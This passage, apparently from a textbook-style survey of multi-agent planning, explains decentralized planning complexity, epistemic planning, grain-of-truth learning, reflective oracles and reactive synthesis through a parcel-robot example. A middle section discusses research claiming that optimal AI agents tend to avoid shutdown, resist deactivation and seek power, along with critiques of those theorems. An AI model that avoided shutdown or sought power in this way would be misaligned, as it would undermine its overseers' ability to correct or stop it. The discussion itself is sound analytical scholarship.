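Suppose there is a 10% chance each minute that a colleague opens or closes the door. If a camera shows the door open as the robot sets out, the chance that it is open two minutes later is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and trying it takes 5.8 minutes on average. If the picture is ten minutes old when the robot arrives, the chance is about 55%. After an hour the picture is practically useless, and the average is back to 9 minutes.

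The robot may have to learn how other people affect its results. In Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. Shoham and colleagues say that using Q-learning unchanged among other agents is unmotivated, because the true value of an action also depends on what the others do. This objection is weak if the others follow a fixed rule, since the learner is then in an ordinary Markov decision process. It is much stronger if they are learning too, because the learner's old estimates then go out of date.

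One alternative that they describe keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a, b) for each combination of actions, along with a belief P(s, b) about how often the others choose b. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max_a Σ_b P(s, b) · Q(s, a, b).

If a colleague starts shutting the door more often, the robot can revise P without relearning how long it takes to walk back from a shut door.

Treating other agents as part of nature can also be a sensible approximation. Shoham and colleagues mention the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs trade against each other. The teams thought about their opponents, but the situation was so complex that their programs mostly predicted future prices and treated those prices as outside events. This should work well as long as a program's own trades hardly move the price.

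### When the others remember

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, distinguish agents that react only to their latest observation from agents that adapt to what happened earlier. Suppose a guard shuts the door if the robot used it the day before. Whether the door is open today then depends on yesterday's route, so the modeller has to add that route to the state. With that addition, the guard again follows a fixed rule based on the state.

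Adding the robot's past actions to the state can greatly increase the number of states. If the guard's decision depends on which of two routes the robot took on each of the last ten days, the number grows by a factor of up to 1,024. Often a summary of those actions is enough. If the decision depends only on how many times the robot has used the door since Monday, the model needs to add only that count and the day of the week to the state.

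The modeller has to know what the guard pays attention to, and Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable without this knowledge. It can be hard to learn by observation, even when the opponent is simple. Learning the rules of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, from its behaviour is NP-complete, even if the rules only have to be approximate.

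### The guard and the route plan

Suppose a guard shuts the door whenever someone sends the robot. The robot's records all come from days when nobody sent it, and the door was open on half of them. The robot treats the guard as part of nature, so it expects the door route to take 9 minutes on average and chooses it over the 10-minute way round. Because the guard shuts the door each time, the trip always takes 14 minutes.

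Having more of these records makes things worse. If the robot starts with 20 records and adds its own experience to them, it takes five trips for its estimate to fall to 0.4, where the two routes look equally fast. If it starts with 1,000 records, this takes 250 trips, and the robot loses 4 minutes on each. The records would be useful if the guard behaved the same way whether or not the robot was coming.

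The robot can solve this problem by including "a delivery is under way" in the state and keeping separate records for delivery days. The guard follows a fixed rule, which the robot will learn after a few trips.

This doesn't work if a guard reads the robot's route plan every morning and shuts the door only when the robot plans to use it. As long as the robot goes round, the porter reports every evening that the door was open, so the short route appears to take 4 minutes. When the robot switches to the short route, it finds the door shut and the trip takes 14. After enough of these trips, its records make the way round look faster again, and the cycle can start over.

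The door is always open under one policy and always shut under the other. There is therefore no single p(s′ | s, a) for the robot to learn, because the probabilities depend on its whole policy π:

p(s′ | s, a, π).

A modeller could return to a single set of transition rules by including the policy in the state, but this can make the state space very large. Even the robot with ten deliveries and two routes had about 10³⁰⁸ policies. If the robot has only two policies, it can compare their results and choose to go round, which takes 10 minutes instead of 14. If the guard also has aims and tries to predict the robot's choice, the problem belongs to game theory.

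### A theorem about power

Both assumptions matter in a debate about whether advanced AI systems would seek power. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would have some means in common, an idea called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent can achieve little once it is switched off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

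They start with a finite Markov decision process without rewards and ask what the best policy would be for different reward functions. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward any policy can collect from s. The discount factor is γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

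The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, so only their long-run outcomes matter. Let D and D′ be two sets of possible long-run outcomes. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping states in pairs turns every outcome in D′ into one in D. Suppose also that the remaining relevant outcomes involve other states. Then take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. Among the rearrangements that favour one set over the other, at least half favour D.

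Suppose the parcel robot can end up in the mail room, at the charging station or switched off, and the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, being switched off is best in two and staying on is best in four. If there were 99 places to stay on instead of two, all with different rewards, staying on would be best in 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. Pac-Man should also avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

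An action can lead to more power without being the best choice, so the theorem isn't true by definition. Suppose a hallway leads to three rooms, and a side door leads more directly to two of them. With uniform rewards, the hallway has a POWER of 3/4 and the side door 2/3. But the side door leads to the best room in two-thirds of cases, so it is the better choice twice as often as the hallway. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with these numbers.

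"Most" refers to a count of the ways rewards can be rearranged among states, but designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Where the theorem needs the assumptions

A policy in this theorem gives an action for each state, so the agent has to see which state it is in. It also has to know the dynamics, since V\* is the value of the best policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number.

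Turner and colleagues give an example with 10^(10^10) actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. A second state offers three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. The second state has more POWER for most distributions of rewards, but a learner that tries actions at random will practically never find those two actions, so it has more control in the first. They therefore define another version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows about. With uniform rewards, a learner in the example's starting state has a POWER of 1/2 while it knows nothing, 3/4 once it can reach three of the five final outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

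The proof also relies on the agent being alone, or on everyone else following a fixed rule, as Pac-Man's ghosts do in the example. It compares a reward function with a rearranged copy while the dynamics stay the same. If being switched off is best for the parcel robot, swapping the rewards for being switched off and for reaching the mail room makes the mail room best, and the robot can still get there. This step can fail if other people react to the robot's goals. For example, if a guard reads each robot's reward function and switches off every robot that would rather stay on, all six reward assignments end with the robot switched off.

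This matters for Turner and colleagues' conclusions. They suggest that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could, and conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. But people who supervise an AI system react to what it seems to be trying to do, and the theorem covers them only if their reactions are a fixed part of the dynamics. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has yet formally explained when seeking power takes power from others.

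### Agents that learn, and agents that compete

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent behave optimally. It considers any rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from A to B if one rearrangement turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If there are n such rearrangements and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among the rearrangements of any given setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B for the rest is retargetable from A to B, but a rule that always chooses A isn't.

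This result also covers agents that have to learn the dynamics. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items in a temple, the learning algorithm DQN never left the first room. No reward function could make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable to anything outside. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can get a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key earns more reward than a sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. The pessimistic parcel robot is like DQN because it never tries the door, so no reward behind the door can affect what it does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and will therefore train agents with a stronger tendency to seek power.

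When there is only one rearrangement, as with the key and the sword, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many settings favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli also don't see how to apply the result to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. The theorem does allow other people to react to the agent's goals, because the rule can be any function of the setting, but then somebody has to show that the outcome is still retargetable. The outcome isn't retargetable in the example of the guard who switches off every robot that would rather stay on.

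In *Instrumental convergence* and two companion posts, Harris and Suo (2022) extended POWER to several agents and ran simulations. They report that agents whose final goals didn't conflict still tended, on average, to compete over states useful as means. For instance, two robots with different parcels to deliver may both need the only charging station. This result bears directly on the question Turner and colleagues left open, but Harris and Suo limit it to the settings they examined. When a reader objected to their model of a human and an AI, they agreed that it is useful for the long run but not for the transition, when the two may differ less. The transition is also when people would have the best chance to react.

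### From useful to pursued

Philosophers have questioned both the theorems and what people infer from them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments about AI risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would make many goals more likely to be achieved from the claim that agents will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to show, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that artificial agents care so little about the consequences that they would pursue power even if it meant disempowering humanity.

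This objection is less a problem for the theorem than for how people apply it. A reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so if it assigns a high enough value to human control, the optimal policy leaves humans in control. Such reward functions are among the theorem's exceptions. The theorem gives no evidence about whether training will produce exceptions as rarely as shuffling rewards does.

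Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right about the idea while assuming less about goals and environments. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and a random process assigns the utilities without favouring any outcome.

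He compares several definitions of power. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option. If the first option extends the set in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Both conditions are very demanding, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

A looser definition requires only that one set of lotteries contain a relabelled copy of the other, regardless of which outcomes the lotteries favour. Under this definition, the prediction fails. Suppose that going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power in this sense, because its first lottery is the upper one with two outcomes swapped, and it has another lottery as well. But the third outcome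 always has probability 1/6, so only the agent's preference between the other two matters. The agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome and down if it prefers the second, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

Tarsney proves more generally that no definition of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options, so power often doesn't predict what an agent will do unless one knows something about its goals.

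Tarsney's framework drops several assumptions of the earlier theorems, but its chance branches still have fixed probabilities, so it can include other people only as chance events. This affects his argument that survival is a form of power. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. That assumption fails if a guard shuts the door whenever the robot is around, because an idle robot and a destroyed one then lead to different results.

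Tarsney expects power to be a better predictor for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome has nearly every lottery available to it, so its position ranks above almost any other. Nobody could do much to interfere with such an agent, so it would be nearly the only cause of change. If people can still stop an agent, a prediction has to include how they would respond.

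## Several agents with their own information and aims

A planner can treat a guard as part of the environment if the guard follows a fixed rule, but not if the planner also has to choose the guard's policy, or if the guard chooses his own policy by predicting what the robot will do. Planning for several agents takes much more computation than planning for one, even when they all want the same thing, because each has to act on its own information. Agents with different aims also have difficulty holding accurate beliefs about each other.

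### Two robots with one goal

Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a building and have to meet at the north or south door to hand over a parcel. Exactly one door is open each day, with equal probability, and the handover succeeds only if both robots go to the open one. Each robot's camera identifies the open door correctly 80% of the time, and the cameras make mistakes independently.

If the robots can share their pictures, they can both follow the same camera and succeed on 80% of days. If they can't communicate, the best they can do is each follow its own camera, which works on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of days.

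A planner can easily miss even this solution. If both robots always go north, they succeed on 50% of days, and switching just one of them to following its camera would lower that to 40%. A planner that starts with both robots always going north and improves one robot's policy at a time will therefore never get beyond 50%.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a general model for problems of this kind, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. For two agents it consists of:

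- a finite set of states, with a known initial state
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent
- the probability p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- the probability that the agents receive observations o₁ and o₂
- a reward that both agents share
- a number of steps, T.

Each agent's policy gives an action for every history of that agent's observations. The planner knows the whole model and computes both policies in advance, so the agents' information differs only while they act. The question is whether some pair of policies has an expected total reward of at least K.

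The table gives the complexity when T is smaller than the number of states:

| | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| The observations, taken together, reveal the state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| They may not reveal the state | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |

Bernstein and colleagues proved the results in the right-hand column. For longer runs, they showed only that the problem is at least as hard as everything in NEXP. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for two agents. Nobody has proved the same for one agent with partial observability, because P and PSPACE might still be equal.

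### Why separate information makes planning harder

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions four times and receives one of two observations after each action. When it chooses an action, it has seen one of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible observation histories, including the empty one. A policy picks an action for each history, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies. Two such agents have 32,768², or about 1.07 billion, pairs of policies. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

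These numbers alone don't explain the difficulty. A single controller that received both agents' observations and chose both their actions would have 85 possible histories and four joint actions, which gives about 10⁵¹ policies. It could avoid comparing them all by finding the best action for each history at the last step and then working backwards, making 85 small decisions. Two separate agents can't plan this way, because the best action for one depends on what the other does after every history it might have seen. In the camera example, a robot that sees "south" should go south if the other robot follows its own camera, but north if the other always goes north.

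The proof of Bernstein and colleagues relies on a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles. The rules specify the tile in one corner and which tiles may be next to each other. The puzzle gives the width of the board in binary, so 20 digits are enough to describe a board a million squares wide, with 10¹² squares in total. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete. They turn the puzzle into a planning problem with four stages:

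1. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent the position of one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
3. Each agent repeats the position it was given, one binary digit at a time. The environment has too few states to store whole positions, so it remembers one digit of each and penalises an agent that gets this digit wrong. The agents don't know which digit it is.
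4. If both agents had the same square, they incur a penalty unless they named the same tile. If they had neighbouring squares, they incur a penalty unless the tiles fit together.

The agents can be sure of avoiding every penalty only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board. A single agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit, even if no valid tiling existed. Police use the same idea when they question two suspects in separate rooms.

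### When cooperation is easier

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for conditions that make these problems easier. The problem is NP-complete if neither agent's actions affect the other's movements or observations, and the observations of both together reveal the state. Each agent can then see its own part of the state and needs only this and the time to choose its actions, so it doesn't have to remember earlier observations. With two actions, two local states and 20 steps, each agent has at most 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) such policies, compared with about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵² policies that depend on the whole history.

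Two robots that drive to a meeting place and always know their own positions satisfy these conditions. If one robot can push an obstacle into the other's path, its actions affect the other's movements and the result no longer applies. The result doesn't cover the robots with cameras either, because their two pictures together don't show which door is open.

If the robots also have only one possible meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, the problem is P-complete, because each robot can take its own fastest route. The problem is also P-complete if the robots can communicate without penalty and doing so reveals the whole state, because they can then act as a single agent. If communication carries a penalty, the robots must also decide when it is worthwhile, and Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding such communication didn't lower the worst-case complexity of the classes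 they studied. They also report a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best policies is NEXP-complete in general.

Their analysis still makes a form of the single-actor assumption, that every change results from the agents' actions. This excludes some outside events that could help the agents coordinate. For example, two rovers that can both see the weather could agree to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't, without exchanging any messages.

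### Problems that a second agent makes undecidable

In some models, adding a second agent means that no algorithm can find a plan in every case where one exists. One example is distributed synthesis, the automatic construction of several programs that must together meet a specification forever, whatever inputs they receive. An algorithm can always decide whether a single program can meet a given specification. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can always decide this for two programs that receive separate inputs and can't communicate. As in the tiling proof, the specification can compare the two programs' outputs, while neither program has access to the other's input. But these programs run forever, so their outputs can describe a computation of unlimited length.

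The problem becomes decidable again if the programs form a chain in which only the first receives outside input and each passes its output to the next. The first program can then compute all the information the later ones have. The computation required still grows extremely quickly with the length of the chain.

In epistemic planning, goals can include what agents know about the world and about each other's knowledge. Suppose the north door is open, but two porters, Anna and Ben, don't know this. If the goal is for both to know that the door is open without either knowing that the other knows, the robot can tell Anna in private and then tell Ben in private.

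A single agent has only finitely many sets of states it might consider possible, so a planner could in principle search them all. With two agents there is no such limit, because Anna may know something about what Ben knows, Ben may know something about that, and so on. According to *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, by Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that it is undecidable whether a plan exists. The problem remains undecidable even if actions can change only what agents believe.

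The problem is decidable if the preconditions of actions concern only facts, such as "the door is open", and not beliefs, such as "Anna knows that Ben doesn't know". It can still be very hard. For a goal with d levels of "knows that", the best general bound that Bolander and colleagues cite is a tower of d + 1 exponentials. The porters' goal has two levels, so its bound is triply exponential time.

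Bolander and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough if actions also change only beliefs. The order of the actions then makes no difference, and repeating an action eventually has no further effect. For instance, telling Anna twice that the door is open has the same effect as telling her once. So the planner only has to decide how many times to use each action, up to some limit. If every action is a public announcement, the problem is NP-complete.

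### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The robots, programs and porters in these examples don't oppose each other. Suppose instead that a robot tries to leave each morning by the north or south door, and a guard shuts one of the two doors. They choose at the same time, and afterwards each sees what the other did. The robot gets a reward of 1 if its door is open; otherwise the guard gets 1. Game theorists call this game "matching pennies".

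Realizability would require each of them to give positive probability to what the other really does. This is impossible if both use deterministic policies and choose the best action according to their beliefs:

1. If the robot gives the guard's true policy positive probability, it eliminates every other policy that keeps making wrong predictions. It eventually becomes almost certain of what the guard will do next.
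2. The same is true of the guard's beliefs about the robot.
3. If the robot expects the guard to shut the north door, it goes south.
4. If the guard expects the robot to go south, he shuts the south door, so the robot's prediction was wrong.

If the robot predicts correctly, the guard must have been wrong, and vice versa, so they can't both learn to predict each other.

They could both be right if each chose a door at random, with a probability of 1/2 for each door. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by doing so. But an agent that believes both doors are equally good has no reason to choose between them with exactly the right probabilities, and could just as well always go north.

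### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition in 1993. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies the other agents actually follow. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly weaker condition, that the agent's beliefs give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive.

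Finding a class of policies that works for every agent is difficult. Each agent's beliefs must allow for any policies from the class that the others use, and its own best policy given those beliefs must also be in the class, because the others have to allow for it. The best policy usually falls outside the class because an agent such as AIXI needs more computing power than the policies it is trying to predict.

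Small classes of policies can work. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. They play every day, and the class contains the policies "cooperate until day t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", for every t, including never.

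If a player is sure that the other will start to defect on day 10, its best policy is usually to start on day 9, and this policy is also in the class. The best policy is in the class whatever probabilities the player assigns to the class's members. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that this is no longer true if the class also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

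Kalai and Lehrer proved that a grain of truth leads to equilibrium under the following conditions:

- The agents play the same game infinitely many times.
- Each knows its own rewards and sees what everyone else does.
- Each treats the other agents' policies as independent of each other.
- Each chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward according to its beliefs.
- Those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

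Then, for any ε above zero, with probability 1, the agents' behavior eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's rewards or assume the others are rational.

### Two impossibility results

The theorem is useful only if agents can have such beliefs in interesting games. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of policies can satisfy four conditions at once:

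- Learnability: each agent learns to predict what the others do.
- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a policy after a simple change to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each agent always has a policy in the class that is within ε of the best response.

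Nachbar's result concerns infinitely repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player benefits from seeing the opponent's choice. The two-door game is one of these. The robot gets 0 if the guard sees the robot's choice first, and 1 if the robot sees the guard's choice first.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that small random changes to the rewards can also prevent rational agents from learning to predict each other. Suppose getting through the north door is worth 1.1 to the robot instead of 1. The robot is then indifferent between the doors only if it thinks the guard will shut the north door with probability 11/21 (about 0.524). At any other probability it prefers one door, and a guard who had learned to predict the robot would exploit that preference. If the size of the change comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that the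 robot holds exactly the belief that makes it indifferent is zero. So the agents don't randomise, and they fail either to predict each other or to act rationally on their predictions.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A robot and a guard could try to predict each other by running each other's programs. But the robot's program would then simulate the guard's program simulating the robot's, and so on without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way round this in 2015, called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The program may make random choices and may consult the same oracle. For programs that output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

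1. If the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
2. If it outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.
3. Otherwise, the oracle may answer either way, and may do so at random.

The third rule applies when the probability is exactly p. It can also apply to programs that sometimes never produce an output.

The oracle needs randomness because a program can ask it whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. If it always answered no, it would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows either answer.

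An agent can use the oracle to choose its best action. Suppose going north has an expected reward V(north) and going south V(south), both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [V(north) − V(south) + 1],

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If north is worth 0.7 and south 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes north. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either door is a best choice.

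Now suppose the robot and the guard both choose in this way, each using the oracle to find out what the other's program will do. If the oracle's answers sent the robot north with probability 0.6, the guard would do better by shutting the north door, so the oracle would have to make him shut it every time. The robot would then do better by going south, so the oracle would have to send it south every time, which contradicts the 0.6. The same argument rules out every probability except 1/2, so the oracle makes them both randomise exactly as the equilibrium requires, although neither has a reason to.

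Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains a grain of truth. They list all programs that can consult the oracle. When a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program on the list gives a proper probability distribution. The class contains every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents who are uncertain which members of the class they face, so these agents can consider each other as hypotheses.

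Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. The class fails Nachbar's purity condition because it includes a random policy that, on day t, uses the oracle to find what the t-th program on the list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so on some day it takes an action that the random policy never takes.

Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that the class is countable, so rewards can't change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes convergence depend on exact ties, which would be strange to rely on in a real building.

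### Learning to play an unknown game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies to a large class of policies if the agents know the game and play it repeatedly. Leike and colleagues claimed this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues argue that the earlier paper didn't state or prove it correctly, and they give a proof. They also show that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although Leike and colleagues had thought they did.

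Bayes-optimal agents can fail if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats "heads, heads, tails", and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time, though it could win every time by always choosing heads. The second could also win every time, by repeating "tails, tails, heads". But because of its prior, each player is convinced that any departure from its current policy will be punished, so they never reach an equilibrium.

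Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it explores more. Leike and colleagues proved that if every agent uses it over the class of environments that programs with the oracle can produce, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds for every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the agents don't have to know at the start that other agents exist.

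This equilibrium covers only situations that the agents reach. They may not know how to respond in other situations, because they have had no opportunity to learn. The agents may also reach equilibrium only after doing permanent damage, because an agent in a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal.

### What the convergence theorems leave open

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to its answers. At stage k, their algorithm proposes answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and tests whether they are consistent by running each program for at most k steps. If it can't extend its current answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. The guesses for each question eventually converge,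 but a robot using the algorithm would never know how accurate its current guess was.

All the agents must also use the same oracle. If the robot's oracle and the guard's resolved ties differently, their predictions might be inconsistent with each other. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for real-world agents. They suggest it might be more reasonable for cooperating agents, such as members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. It is hardest to justify for a robot and a guard with opposite aims, since they have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

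An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Bayesian players with the small class of policies described above either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever. If each initially thinks it likely enough that the other will soon defect, both defect on the first day. Every policy in the class then continues to defect, so each player correctly expects the other to defect, and defecting is the best response. But each gets 1 a day instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A grain of truth helps agents learn what the others are doing, but it doesn't help them choose among several equilibria.

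### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also predict its own behaviour instead of planning. Self-AIXI, for example, predicts its later actions and chooses the current action with the highest expected reward given those predictions. If the parcel robot works this way, it judges "go to the door" partly by predicting whether it will turn back promptly if the door is shut. If it wrongly predicts that it would stand there for an hour, it will take the way round.

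Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's own policy is among those it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of policies for which this is true. They don't fully prove that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, because the argument also depends on a technical condition on how the agent behaves in situations it doesn't normally reach. Nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies this condition.

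*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to several agents. Its agents have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. An agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about what other agents will do. For example, if two robots run copies of the same program, one robot's choice is strong evidence about the other's.

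This can lead to cooperation even if the agents play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Suppose a player thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability c, whichever choice that is. With the rewards used above, its expected reward is

- 3c if it cooperates
- c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c if it defects.

Cooperating is better if c is above 2/3, and for an exact copy c is 1. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its action as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, a causal decision theorist takes the other's choice as fixed and defects, which always earns 1 more. Philosophers have long disagreed about which theory is right. The paper favors evidential reasoning for agents that are part of the world they are predicting.

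The paper defines a new kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium. The paper again uses reflective oracles to construct suitable beliefs over a class that includes every computable universe.

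As in AIXI, the prior favours short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can describe much of both agents. The agents therefore start out expecting others to resemble them, without the designer adding this as an assumption.

A player that always cooperates never observes what the other player would have done if it had defected. It may falsely believe that if it defected, the other would too, and convergence to a subjective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that it will find out. This matters most when the other player only seems similar. A guard who has learned that the robot cooperates with anyone who resembles it could imitate the robot until he wants to shut the door.

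## Domain knowledge as an assumption about the environment

A robot that can't predict a guard may still know something about him, for example that he never keeps the door shut for more than an hour. Domain knowledge consists of statements like this about how a particular environment behaves. This knowledge is incomplete, because it doesn't determine what the guard will do at any given moment, but it can be enough to guarantee that the robot gets through.

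### A game against the environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a policy that achieves its goal whatever the environment does. Pnueli and Rosner gave the problem its standard form in 1989 as a game between two players. The environment controls some yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is open, and the agent controls others, such as whether the robot walks forward. At each step the environment sets its facts, and the agent sees them before setting its own. An environment strategy specifies the environment's next move for every history of the agent's actions. A policy and an environment strategy together produce one run, an endless sequence of steps. A policy solves the problem if its run meets the goal against every environment strategy.

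The goal is usually a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step until then.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.

Suppose the way round is closed for repairs, so the parcel robot has to use the door. Its goal is F through. No policy guarantees success, because one environment strategy keeps the door shut for ever.

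Adding the assumption GF open means that from any step onwards there is always another step at which the door is open. The robot can now guarantee that it gets through by waiting at the door and walking through the first time it is open. This assumption is too weak if walking through takes two steps, because the door could open for a single step each time and shut in front of the robot. The robot would then need GF (open ∧ X open), which means that there is always another time when the door is open for two steps in a row.

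The assumption puts no limit on how long the robot waits. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, describe a similar example, in which a robot vacuum cleaner mustn't clean a room while the cat is in it. If the cat eventually leaves each room, the robot can guarantee that both rooms get clean. They prove that some problems of this kind have a solution but none that finishes within a fixed number of steps. A designer who knows that the door never stays shut for longer than 5 minutes can guarantee that the parcel arrives within 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 minutes, which is faster than the way round even when the way round is open.

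### Which statements qualify

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, ask what an agent may assume about its environment. They define an environment assumption as any non-empty set Ω of environment strategies, namely those the agent considers possible. A goal is a set Γ of runs. A policy π achieves Γ assuming Ω if

run(π, e) ∈ Γ for every e in Ω.

If Ω were empty, there would be no runs to check, and every policy would achieve every goal.

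Under this definition, different amounts of knowledge correspond to different sets. If Ω contains every environment strategy, the agent knows nothing about how the environment will respond. If Ω contains only one strategy, the agent can work out every response in advance, as the planner could with the three blocks. Most domain knowledge lies between these extremes.

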